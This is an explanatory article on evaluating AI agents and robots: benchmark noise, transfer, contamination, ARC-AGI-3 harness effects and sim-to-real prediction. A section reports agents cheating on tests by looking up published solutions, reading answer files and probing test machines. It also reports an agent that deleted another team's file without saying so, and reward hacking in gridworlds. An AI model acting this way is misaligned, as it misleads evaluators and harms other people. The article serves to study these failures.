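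Single benchmarks are noisier than averages. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the starting model scored 6.7% and the three trained agents scored 13.5%, 12.4% and 8.6%. A single training run could therefore have shown a gain of about 7 points or about 2. Some of this variation is evaluation noise. Two tests of the same saved agent differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks and by about 11 on a finance benchmark with only 50 tasks.

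### Training on one kind of task and testing on another

Raoof and colleagues also varied the source of the reinforcement-learning tasks while keeping the rest of the training the same. These are the scores for the starting model and for models trained on four of the eight sources. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs in public software, and the researchers used 100 of its 500 tasks here. OT-TBLite is a set of 100 command-line tasks in the style of Terminal-Bench.

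| Source of training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | OT-TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.7% | 14.8% | 6.7% |
| Short Python functions | 35.7% | 16.0% | 13.5% |
| Bugs in real software | 28.7% | 16.8% | 6.7% |
| Programming contests | 23.7% | 13.8% | 7.9% |
| Plain English to shell commands | 21.0% | 14.5% | 6.7% |

The best training source is the one that least resembles the tests. Its solutions average about 20 lines, and the agent never has to navigate a large program. By contrast, training on shell commands had no measurable effect on scores in the command-line benchmarks.

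The difficulty of the training tasks may matter more than their resemblance to the test. Both sets of tasks were contest problems, but the agent earned a reward on about half its attempts at the short functions, while its success rate on the other set began at 6%. If all the tasks in that other set were equally hard, all eight attempts would fail on about 61% of them, and the agent would learn nothing from those tasks. At a success rate of 50%, all eight attempts would fail on fewer than 1% of tasks.

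Most sources had only one training run, so differences of a point or two between them mean little. The winning source's score is also somewhat inflated because it was chosen as the best of eight on these same benchmarks. Its two near-repeats averaged 21.2% and 19.7%, still above the runner-up's 17.4%, which suggests that most of its lead was real.

Two agents that started from the same model also developed different tool-use habits after training on different tasks. After training on short functions, one agent made 31% more tool calls per attempt on SWE-bench. After training on freelance jobs that a language model had marked, the other made 8% fewer in the corresponding comparison.

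In larger models, much of the gain from reinforcement learning can fail to transfer beyond the training environment. Raoof and colleagues tested two agents that other teams had built from the same 32-billion-parameter model, using reinforcement learning on about 4,500 software tasks each. On SWE-bench Verified, the original model scored 29.1% and the two agents scored 39.4% and 42.2%. On the other six benchmarks, which included medical, financial and general research tasks, the average rose less than a third as much, from 21.8% to 24.8% and 24.1%. One agent's score on Aider Polyglot, a test of code editing, fell from 28.9% to 17.3%.

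Imitation can have the same effect. Training one smaller model by imitation to resolve software issues raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 13.2% to 37.6% but lowered its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 2.2% to 0.7%.

These comparisons change the type of task, and sometimes the tools as well, so they don't isolate the effect of either. Raoof and colleagues tested each of these agents both in a common harness and in the one its developers had used, then reported the higher score. This is fair to agents that depend on their own harness, but it hides how much their scores drop in another. Testing the effect of a changed interface would require reporting both scores.

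### Why "unseen" is hard to establish

When a generator builds the robot's test maps from new level seeds, the tester can compare them with the training maps and remove any repeats. A language model's developers can rarely rule out overlap so conclusively. For example, SWE-bench tasks come from public software projects whose real fixes are also public, so a model's pretraining data may include the bug, the fix and a forum discussion of both.

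Exact copies of a solution are fairly easy to find in a training set, but translations and paraphrases are much harder to recognise. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data at all. Raoof and colleagues point out that the paper on DeepSeek V4, a model whose weights anyone can download, has more than 50 pages on its design and training but only two paragraphs on the training data.

Memorisation can raise a score considerably. A model that has in effect memorised 20% of the test tasks and can solve 40% of the rest will score 52%, which is 12 points higher than it would score on new tasks.

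Researchers who call a benchmark "unseen" therefore have to specify the point from which it was unseen. Raoof and colleagues did not use their held-out benchmarks to develop their training method, so those benchmarks are a good check on it. However, most of them were already public, and the underlying model may have trained on some of their contents.

Private test sets help because a task that has never been online cannot be in data collected from the web. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security start-up, keeps its test items private for this reason. Outsiders then have to trust that the questions are sound and the marking is correct. Testing can also make the questions less private, because a company that runs its model on its own servers receives every question. Running the model offline on the tester's computers avoids this.

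Keeping test questions secret does not help if the agent can look up the answers during the test. NIST, the US government's standards institute, calls this "solution contamination", meaning that the agent uses information it was not meant to have and would not have in the real situation. Evaluators can prevent this by controlling what the agent can access, which is separate from keeping the questions out of its training data.

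### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games designed to be new to the player. The agent isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by playing (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). A new game can change the layout, dynamics and reward together, while later levels of the same game are closer to new instances. An agent with one fixed way of playing would do badly, so the benchmark mainly tests whether an agent can adapt.

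The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3 and holds back some of the games for testing. When it introduced the benchmark in March 2026, in a paper of the same name, people could solve all the games and the leading models scored under 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the semi-private games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to score 100% in November.

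The 100% came from a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard set-up, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The gap between the two set-ups was larger for the earlier model.

| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

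Memory is the most likely explanation. The standard harness lets a model save notes for later use. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described tests of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a harness that also kept its earlier reasoning and used "compaction". Compaction shortens a long history so that the model can keep using it. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level with the standard one.

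More thinking time does not seem to explain the gap. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reported in October that GPT-6 Astra used maximum reasoning effort in the standard run, which scored lower, and high effort in the adapted run.

The model achieved the 100% score with a particular kind of memory, so the credit does not belong to the model alone. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness, but this is an overstatement if the adapted harness mainly preserves the model's own reasoning, because the model still has to work out every game. Performance also depended on memory in Reveron-Fonseca's grid experiment, where the agent lost 28 points when its state was erased at every step.

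Which score to use depends on the question. The 100% matters most to someone who will run the model with the adapted harness. The 70.3% is more useful for comparing models from several companies under the same conditions, although a common harness may suit some models better than others. If the harness is likely to change in use, the gap of about 30 points is the most informative result. The adapted score is also at its maximum, so it can hardly distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra from its predecessor, whereas their standard scores differ by 7.6 points.

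By November the format was eight months old, and developers could practise on the public games and build similar ones, though the games a model was tested on may still have been new to it. The November scores were therefore closer to a test of new instances of a familiar type of task, whereas the March scores were closer to a test of an unfamiliar type. Companies have not made public how much they trained on similar games, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement this explains.

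### High scores from cheating

A checking program can also pass work that a person would reject. Exploiting this flaw is the language-model version of a shortcut, except that the agent may find it during the test instead of learning it in training.

Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates published in December 2026 included 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A program that measured only free space would have recorded a success.

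Each scenario variant ran five times, but repeats of one scenario are weak evidence about others, just as ten attempts on one map are weak evidence about new maps. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs, is 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of the best few models is therefore uncertain, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

Cheating can account for a large part of a benchmark score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked every attempt for cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the test's own files.

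The strictest instructions not to cheat lowered the models' cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, which was still too high, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's own computers. Four models cheated more under an instruction meant to prevent it. Each model attempted 23 tasks once under each instruction, so some of those four increases could be chance.

Cheating is difficult to count. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to review each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats the result as a lower bound because the reviewer may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent may still find others.

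An agent that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it, which weakens the evidence from every stage of testing.

Raoof and colleagues looked for signs that their agent had learned to exploit the checking program. After training, it made more tool calls and more mistakes with them, which would be unexpected if it had found an easy trick. It also solved 18 of 100 SWE-bench tasks that the starting model had failed, and failed only one that the starting model had solved. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, and ruling out cheating on those 18 tasks would require reading the repairs.

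## The argument for testing in simplified environments first

A team can let its robot make its first mistakes on a simulated grid or beside a real drop. The argument for starting on the grid has four premises:

1. A simple environment allows many cheap repetitions.
2. The tester can vary one factor at a time there and knows what the right behaviour is.
3. Some failures there come from faults that would persist in realistic use.
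4. Failures in realistic use cost more.

The third premise is the hardest to establish. If it is false, a simple test rejects robots for faults that would never have mattered.

### Cheap repetitions

Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019), in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced bsuite, a set of small experiments that each target a basic ability, such as memory or exploration. No environment takes more than 30 minutes to run, and a full evaluation of the researchers' DQN agent cost less than $6 at August 2019 prices. The researchers compare the experiments to unit tests, which check one part of a program at a time. Suppose a team improves its agent's exploration and the agent does no better on a large task. A few small tests might show that the agent explores well but cannot connect a reward with an action more than 20 steps earlier, while another large run might cost thousands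 of dollars and still not explain the failure.

Small environments also allow enough training runs for reliable comparisons. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) re-examined several improvements to DQN on small tasks. It reports that the confidence intervals from 10 runs were too wide to support conclusions, while 100 runs gave narrower ones with little extra computing. The same increase would be impractical in most large environments.

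Tests that use less compute can lead researchers to reject a sound method, though, especially if they cut training short. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, compared Atari algorithms after 100,000 steps of training and over the usual 200 million frames. After the short training, a simple 2016 design called dueling had a median score of 23%, on a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%. Three algorithms that estimate the whole distribution of future rewards scored only 5–9%, although algorithms of that kind had led the field with long training.

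The explanation involves regret, here the total reward an agent loses over K episodes by not following the best policy from the start. Korkmaz uses a known result in which regret grows roughly as

d√K + √d × I × K

where d is the size of the model and I is the error it can never remove, however long it trains. Take a small model with d = 25 and I = 0.1, and a large one with d = 100 and I = 0.001:

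| Episodes | Regret, small model | Regret, large model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,500 | 10,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 525,000 | 110,000 |

Screening after 10,000 episodes would keep the small model and reject the one that does far better in the end. Shrinking the environment is a safer way to save money than shortening the training, because in a small environment every candidate can train until its score levels off.

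Other shortcuts may do less harm. *Atari-5* (2022) selected five games to represent the full Atari suite, then checked whether using only those games would have changed the conclusions of a published comparison of four algorithms. The conclusions would have been materially the same, although one comparison is limited evidence.

### One factor at a time

In bsuite's memory test, the agent observes either +1 or −1 at the first step and has to repeat that number at the last step. Only the length of the episode varies, from 1 step to 100. Every agent receives the time step, which rules out the clock effect that Reveron-Fonseca found. Osband and colleagues found that A2C with a memory network did well in episodes of up to 30 steps and no better than chance in longer ones. This cutoff made the cause easy to find, because the training algorithm had passed error signals back through only 30 steps.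 A low score on a large game would not have shown that the agent's memory failed beyond 30 steps.

Some faults appear only at a larger scale. In bsuite's "deep sea" test, the agent moves down an N × N grid one row at a time, going left or right at each step. It loses 0.01/N points for each move to the right, but earns an extra point if it goes right every time. An agent that moves at random finds this reward with probability 2⁻ᴺ in each episode. With N = 10, it finds the reward about ten times in 10,000 episodes, so a poor explorer may still learn the task. With N = 20, the chance of finding it at all in 10,000 episodes is about 1%. Of three agents, only Bootstrapped DQN, which was designed for exploration, performed well as the grid grew.

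Increasing the difficulty in steps can expose a fault that one small test would miss. But it does not help with faults that depend on something the simple environment leaves out. For example, testing in a grid with no internet connection cannot show that an agent would look up the answers online, as some agents did in Kouremetis's cybersecurity tests. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026), which uses some older grid environments, accepts that their size is a real limitation for claims about deep reinforcement learning.

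In a simplified environment, researchers can define the right behaviour in advance, which is as useful as controlling the difficulty. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of grids, none larger than 10 × 10, each with two scoring rules. The agent receives the first as its reward. The second, called the performance function, is hidden from the agent and measures what the designer wants. In the boat race, for example, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while the hidden score measures its progress round the track. Stepping back and forth on one arrow tile earns as much reward as sailing round, but the hidden score stays near zero. In realistic use, the designer often has no second score to check against.

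On a small grid, the tester can also calculate the best possible result. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that one can list every state and action and solve the grid exactly with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the goal. If a robot fails, the tester can then check whether any policy could have succeeded.

A successor to bsuite goes further and creates the best policy before the task. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, generate a random neural network, treat its choices as correct and reward the agent for matching them. If the agent's actions differ from the correct ones by e on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, the basic reward for a step is

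max(0, 1 − 4e)

An agent that always chooses the middle of the range has an average error of 0.25 and earns a reward of about 0, while a perfect agent earns 1. The tester can separately change the number of actions, the frequency of rewards or the complexity of the correct policy. Training keeps every state variable between 0 and 1, so tests can widen that range in steps, starting with −0.1 to 1.1, for example. However, a random network's choices do not correspond to any particular job, so it is hard to say what a failure would mean for a delivery robot.

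*Jaxnasium* (2026), a library that gives access to 333 environments, offers the original bsuite tasks alongside 85 newer grid worlds.

### Faults that persist

Leike and colleagues suggest treating their grids as "minimal safety checks". They argue that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a tiny grid is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated setting, where testing is much harder. They trained two algorithms, A2C and an extension of DQN called Rainbow. In the boat race, both learned to step back and forth instead of sailing round the track. In another grid, the agents learned to cross a lake of lava. When the researchers then moved the crossing by one square, some agents ran straight into the lava. Reaching the goal earned 50 points, but the agents averaged −78.5 and −72.5 on the altered map.

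The researchers trained each algorithm with 20 seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. This makes the boat race result more convincing, since even the better runs had the fault.

Nine years later, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) found the boat race fault in language models. For *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, they converted the grids to text and tested the models on them. GPT-5-mini got stuck moving between two squares to collect the same reward. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models that had done badly on both the visible reward and the hidden score. After training, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters collected about 22 points of visible reward, but their hidden scores ended near 0 out of a possible 50 or so. In another grid, a longer history and prompts that encouraged exploration did not solve the same kind of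 problem.

The fault affected both small networks and language models, which is fairly good evidence that it comes from optimising a flawed reward. The evidence about realistic use is weaker because the environment was still a boat race on a grid. Çağatan and Zhao consider transfer to agents that write code or use tools undemonstrated, and stronger models than theirs are now available.

Their results may also include an unfair failure, because the prompts did not state the goal. When the researchers told one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. A related reasoning model had scored 48 without being told. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the missing instruction was not the main problem, but supplying it closed more than half of the gap between the two models. A company that always states the goal would learn more from the test that includes the instruction.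 Leike and colleagues defend keeping part of the goal hidden, because real reward functions often omit something that matters.

An undeserved pass is harder to notice. In a grid with an off switch, where the agent should neither seek nor avoid being shut down, the same reasoning model got about the highest possible hidden score. But its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown tile for an object to collect and walked into it. It could easily behave differently if it understood the tile.

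Some later environments are more realistic than grids. Tomilin and colleagues' CRAX tasks, for example, use simulated three-dimensional worlds in which agents detect their surroundings with laser sensors. Each task has a reward, a separate cost for unsafe behaviour and a limit on that cost. A team can use a grid to find a fault with little compute, then use tasks like these to check whether the fault still occurs when the agent has a body that moves realistically.

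### The cost of failure and the temptation to tune

Mistakes in a simulator waste only computing time. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators as a Proxy*, contrast this with a water treatment plant, where an agent controlling the chemicals can do damage by experimenting with a bad dose. They also describe a cheaper middle stage, in which an engineer supervises a factory robot during its early learning.

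Because failures in a simulator have no consequences, researchers are also tempted to tune an agent to the simulator. They can try many settings, discard the failures and report only the best result, but they can't undo the effects of a bad setting in a real plant. Vandergrift and colleagues cite PQN, an algorithm that learns quickly from as many as 1,024 copies of a simulator running at once. On a simple game, it was much slower with one copy than with 128. A team whose agent will keep learning in one real building should therefore test it with one copy.

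An agent can also fit the quirks of a particular set of tests. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), which argues for generating large numbers of environments, reports the objection that agents may overfit to these environments and fail to transfer. Leike and colleagues say that an agent trained using their hidden score would not count as progress. Even with new maps, the team can still tune an agent to the generator, so it also needs a final test that it had no part in designing.

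Patterson and colleagues argue that insights into why an algorithm behaves differently tend to generalise better than rankings on a few environments. For example, a team can check in its own system whether A2C forgets after 30 steps because its training looks back 30 steps. That makes the explanation much easier to use than the fact that A2C came second in a ranking.

### What a screen saves

In this invented example, a team has 100 candidate robots, 20 of them sound. A realistic trial costs 50 per robot, and each unsound robot causes another 500 in damage during the trial. A simple screen costs 1 per robot and passes 90% of the sound robots and 30% of the unsound ones. The last column is for a screen that passes 90% of both kinds.

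| | No screen | Informative screen | Uninformative screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound robots in the trial | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Unsound robots in the trial | 80 | 24 | 72 |
| Cost of screening | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of trials | 5,000 | 2,100 | 4,500 |
| Cost of damage | 40,000 | 12,000 | 36,000 |
| Total cost | 45,000 | 14,200 | 40,600 |
| Sound share of robots in the trial | 20% | 43% | 20% |

The informative screen saves 30,800 but rejects two sound robots, so it is worthwhile unless a sound robot is worth more than 15,400. It also more than doubles the share of sound robots in the trial. Most of the robots that pass are still unsound, which is a good reason to keep supervising the trial.

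A lower cost doesn't prove that a screen works. The uninformative screen appears to save 4,400, but only because fewer robots reach the trial. Discarding ten robots at random would save 4,500.

In this example, the informative screen would still break even at a cost of 309 per robot, including the cost of any delay, which is a common complaint about early stages. The case for the screen is weaker if most candidates are already sound. With 80 sound robots out of 100, it would save 8,000 but lose eight sound robots, so it would be a mistake if each was worth more than 1,000. If testing in the final environment is cheap and harmless, as when an agent will only ever play a video game, the team may as well test there straight away.

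A second screen can help a great deal if it catches faults that the first one misses. If it had the same pass rates as the first but made unrelated errors, about 16 sound and 7 unsound robots would remain, and the total cost would fall to about 4,900. If it missed exactly the same unsound robots as the first, it would remove none of those remaining. Testing on a thousand more maps with the charger in the same corner would probably have this problem.

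### Why failing can mean more than passing

Before the screen, the odds that a robot is sound are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. A pass multiplies the odds by

0.9 / 0.3 = 3

which makes them 3 to 4. A failure divides them by

0.7 / 0.1 = 7

which makes them 1 to 28, or a probability of about 3%. Failing this screen is therefore stronger evidence than passing it.

The same holds for any informative test that fails a smaller share of sound robots than the share of unsound robots it passes. Here those shares are 10% and 30%. A relevant simple test usually meets this condition, because a sound robot should find it easy and many faults will not show up in it. With a very strict test, a pass can be stronger evidence than a failure. If the test passed 50% of sound robots and 5% of unsound ones, a pass would multiply the odds by 10 and a failure would divide them by only 1.9.

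A test is relevant if it depends on an ability the robot will need in use, or if it could expose a fault that would matter there. A robot that will work beside a drop has to cope with slips, so a slippery grid is relevant, but Pong probably isn't. A sound robot must also be able to pass the test with the information it has. A tester can check this by running a policy known to be good, perhaps one calculated by dynamic programming from the same observations. A robot with a deliberately planted fault should fail the same test.

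The team should also test the version it intends to use, with the same sensors, memory and instructions. In one of Çağatan and Zhao's grids, the smaller models kept heading for the water as if it were the goal. One training run of the 14-billion-parameter model reached nearly the maximum score, so it would have been a mistake to reject the large model because a small one failed.

Even with these checks, a team can learn how often its screen rejects sound robots only if it follows up some of the failures, because otherwise it will see only robots that passed in realistic use. It could give a few randomly chosen rejected robots a closely supervised trial.

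### Stages for the grid robot

The following plan is an illustration, with every pass condition fixed before the team sees any results.

| Stage | Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeated training | 59 training runs with new training seeds | Every robot reaches the charger on at least 95% of the training maps |
| 2. New maps | 630 unseen maps from the same generator | At most two failures |
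| 3. Broken cues | 210 maps without the green line, 210 with the charger moved and 210 with both changes | At most two failures on each set |
| 4. Slippery floors | 1,000 episodes on the original grid at each slip probability: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 | Average return of at least 1.5 on every floor |
| 5. Supervised trial | 100 trips in the real building, with a barrier in front of the drop | No contact with the barrier and at most two other failures |

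After the first stage, the team uses a separate set of maps to pick the one robot that goes on to the later stages. Training 59 robots for the first stage may take more compute than the other simulated stages combined, so a team that will never retrain its robot could skip that stage.

The second stage could have used 300 maps and allowed no failures, instead of 630 maps and two failures. By the 3/n rule and its extension to two failures, passing either test shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. But a robot that fails on one map in 1,000 has a 74% chance of passing the 300-map test and a 97% chance of passing the 630-map test. When runs are easy to repeat, a longer test that allows a few failures is a better choice because it is less likely to reject a sound robot.

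The condition for slippery floors rules out a robot that always takes the short route, because its average return falls to 1.2 at a slip probability of 0.15, below the required 1.5. A robot that takes the long route passes on every floor. The team chose 1.5 because it cares more about avoiding falls than about speed on a dry floor. If it chose the threshold after seeing the scores, it could pick one that justified whichever robot it already had.

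If the robot fails in the real building, the team first has to find the cause. If a wheel is loose, the team has to repair it and run a new supervised trial. If the policy is at fault, the team should try to build a quick simulated test that reproduces the failure, and check that the original policy fails it. The team then adds the test to the earliest stage where it fits. If nobody can reproduce the fault in simulation, the team has to keep checking for it in the supervised trial.

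A retrained robot starts testing again from the first stage, because training that fixes one fault can introduce another. It also needs new maps at every stage. The maps that exposed the fault can be added to the training set, but they are no longer an independent test.

The team also needs a rule against repeating a failed trial with the same robot in the hope that it passes by chance. A robot that would hit the barrier on 2% of trips has a 13% chance of completing 100 trips without touching it. With three attempts, the chance of at least one clean trial rises to 35%. Unless something relevant has changed, the team should therefore add the new trips to the old ones and count every failure. Even a robot that completes 100 clean trips could still have a 3% chance of hitting the barrier on each trip, so the barrier should stay up when the robot starts work.

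## How well simplified tests predict real performance

In the plan for the grid robot, the supervised trial in the real building is the first test outside a simulator. Suppose the robot reaches its charger on 95% of simulated maps but on only 60% of its trips in the building. The building is a new instance because its layout is new to the robot. The wheels also grip the floor differently than in the simulator, which changes the dynamics, and the camera's blurred, unevenly lit pictures change the observations.

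The team can separate these causes by adding them to the simulator one at a time. It could scan the building and test the robot in a simulated copy, then add the wheel slip measured on the real floor. If success is 93% in the plain copy and 70% with realistic slip, the layout accounts for about 2 points of the drop and the slip for 23. The other 10 points come from the camera or something else the simulator leaves out.

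Simplified tests can miss the effects of slow computation. Many simulators wait while the policy computes its next move, but real objects keep moving. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, reports real-world trials of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The original model succeeded in 71.3% of trials, an 8-bit compressed version in 58.1%, and a 4-bit version in 71.9%. OpenVLA's developers attributed the 8-bit version's lower score to slower computation, but with 80 trials per version, the 13-point drop could be due to chance.

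### Success rates and rankings

A simulated test can be used to predict how often a policy will succeed in reality, or which of two policies will do better. It may be good at one and bad at the other, as in this invented example:

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 45% |
| C | 65% | 30% |
| D | 50% | 10% |

The simulated ranking of the four policies is correct, but every simulated success rate is 30 to 40 percentage points too high. A team could therefore use the simulated results to pick the best policy, A, but if it accepted every policy with a simulated success rate of at least 50%, it would deploy all four when only A qualifies.

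Researchers usually measure agreement with Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. That line can be anywhere on the graph, so a high correlation, such as the 0.998 here, is no evidence that the simulated rates are right.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) also warns that r can be unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. It recommends adding measures based on rank, including the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each policy i, this takes the largest real difference from any policy j that the simulation puts on the wrong side of it, then averages over the policies:

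MMRV = average over i of max |realᵢ − realⱼ|, over wrongly ordered pairs

If B and C swapped their simulated scores, each would have a violation of 15 points and the other two policies would have none, so the MMRV would be (0.15 + 0.15) / 4 = 0.075. Swapping two policies that perform almost equally well in reality would barely raise the MMRV, which is sensible because choosing the worse one would reduce real performance only slightly.

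### The same policies in both settings

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian and colleagues, 2019), an early study, tested robots that learn by reinforcement learning to navigate to a given point. The researchers scanned a real space and ran the same navigation tests in the simulated copy and on a physical robot. With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, so competition scores poorly predicted which robot would navigate better in the real space.

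Much of the problem was that the agents had learned to slide along walls after hitting them, which let them take shortcuts through gaps too narrow for a real robot. After Kadian and colleagues tuned the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. They chose the settings to maximise this correlation, so it may be somewhat lower for new robots and rooms.

The usual reference for robot arms is SIMPLER, a simulated benchmark. According to Gao and colleagues, its developers compared simulated and real results for six saved versions of policies for a Google robot on three types of task, and found an average r of 0.924 and an MMRV of 0.056. They also tried a less resource-intensive method, which measures how far a policy's movements differ from those in recorded demonstrations. Its correlation with real success was only 0.308. This measure can mislead because a policy can choose a different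 movement that works just as well, or make a small error that grows as the task goes on.

More recent studies mostly report high correlations too. *DREAM* (2026) and *SimFoundry* (2026) build simulated copies of real scenes, while *WorldComposer* (2026) builds similar scenes with some variation. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physics engine with a neural network that generates video of the effects the robot's actions would have.

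| Study | Policies compared | Agreement with real results |
|---|---|---|
| DREAM | Three, on each of two tasks | r = 0.98 and 0.99, ranking correct on both tasks |
| WorldComposer | Four types, on three tasks | r = 0.91 |
| SimFoundry | Several types | Average r = 0.911, MMRV = 0.018 |
| RoboWorld | Eight | r = 0.989 |

These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear because they come from only three policies. With so few, unrelated scores would produce a correlation of at least 0.98, positive or negative, about 13% of the time, and a random ranking would be correct one time in six. DREAM's result is more convincing because it holds on both tasks, but both tasks used the same three policies.

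The policies in such studies also tend to differ widely in success rate. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time is fairly easy to tell from one that succeeds 60% of the time. Developers more often have to choose between two versions of the same policy whose success rates differ by a few points, and a high correlation over a wide range is weak evidence that a simulator can tell those versions apart.

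RoboWorld covers the most policies in the table. The researchers compared its results with RoboArena, a ranking based on real trials at several institutions, and reproduced the benchmark in about 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor. But RoboArena ranks policies by asking people which of two did better, so the agreement between the two supports RoboWorld's rankings, not its success rates. A language model judges the generated videos, so a result can be wrong because the video is unrealistic or because the model misreads it.

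The most extensive real testing that Gao and colleagues describe was for another video simulator, based on Google's Veo model. Its developers compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot in more than 1,600 real trials, or about 40 per version and task if the trials were spread evenly.

Simulated success rates can be too low, as in DREAM, or slightly too high, as in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), so a team cannot correct them by subtracting a standard amount. The 2026 study tested policies from 20 starting positions on each of four tasks. These positions came from the range on which the researchers had trained the simulator, so the study does not show how accurate the simulator is elsewhere.

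*PolaRiS* (2025) illustrates how agreement between simulated and real results can depend on a detail of the method. Its developers briefly trained each policy on simulated data before testing, to adapt it to simulated images. They then ran 50 simulated trials per task, compared with 20 real trials per policy in each environment, and reported strong correlations. When the SimFoundry researchers tested policies in PolaRiS without the extra training, the average correlation was more than 0.59 lower than SimFoundry's, which puts it at about 0.32 or less. That test was run by a rival and left out a step that PolaRiS normally includes, but anyone who uses that step is no longer testing exactly the policy that will run on the robot.

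Simulated scores can also stop matching real performance once developers optimise for them. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) points out that even small differences between simulation and reality make it hard to improve real performance this way. A version that scores well by exploiting the simulator, as the wall-sliding robots did, will look like an improvement. The paper's remedy is to test one task at a time in many generated scenes.

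### Combining simulated and real trials

A team can use a few real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. It runs N simulated trials, and for n of them it also runs a real trial from the same starting position. Then

estimated real rate = average of the N simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the n pairs

If the simulator is 30 points too optimistic, the second term will be about −30 points and will cancel the error. Whether this saves real trials depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. Suppose real and simulated results both have variance v and a correlation of r from trial to trial, and that N is very large. The variance of the estimate is then

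2v(1 − r) / n

whereas n real trials on their own would give v / n. The simulator helps only if r is above 0.5. With r = 0.9, ten pairs are worth 50 real trials, but with r = 0.3 the team would do better to ignore the simulator. (A more careful method gives a poor simulator less weight, so it does no harm but adds little.)

In this formula, r is the correlation between paired real and simulated trials, not the correlation across policies given in the table of studies. A simulator can rank policies almost perfectly and still be bad at predicting whether a policy will fail on its next attempt. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) found that correlations between paired trials can be low, and that they depend on the task, the policy and the kind of change being tested. To raise them, the researchers used the same random seed for the real and simulated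 trials. They also replaced each simulated trial with the average of 20, started from slightly different positions within a 2-centimetre square.

### What ten real trials can settle

All these comparisons treat the real results as the truth, but real results are noisy too. With 20 trials, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* shows how much noise there can be in practice. The study, which used no simulation, trained four kinds of policy to imitate human demonstrations on a robot arm costing a few hundred dollars, then scored 1,340 attempts to put a green ball in a basket. Each block of trials used the same ten arrangements of the ball and two distracting red ones.

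One of the policies was SmolVLA, a small pretrained model. With 200 demonstrations and four training seeds, it produced these results:

| | Seed A | Seed B | Seed C | Seed D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in ten trials | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Trials in which the arm never started | 8 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Successes once the arm had started | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 6 | 7 of 10 |

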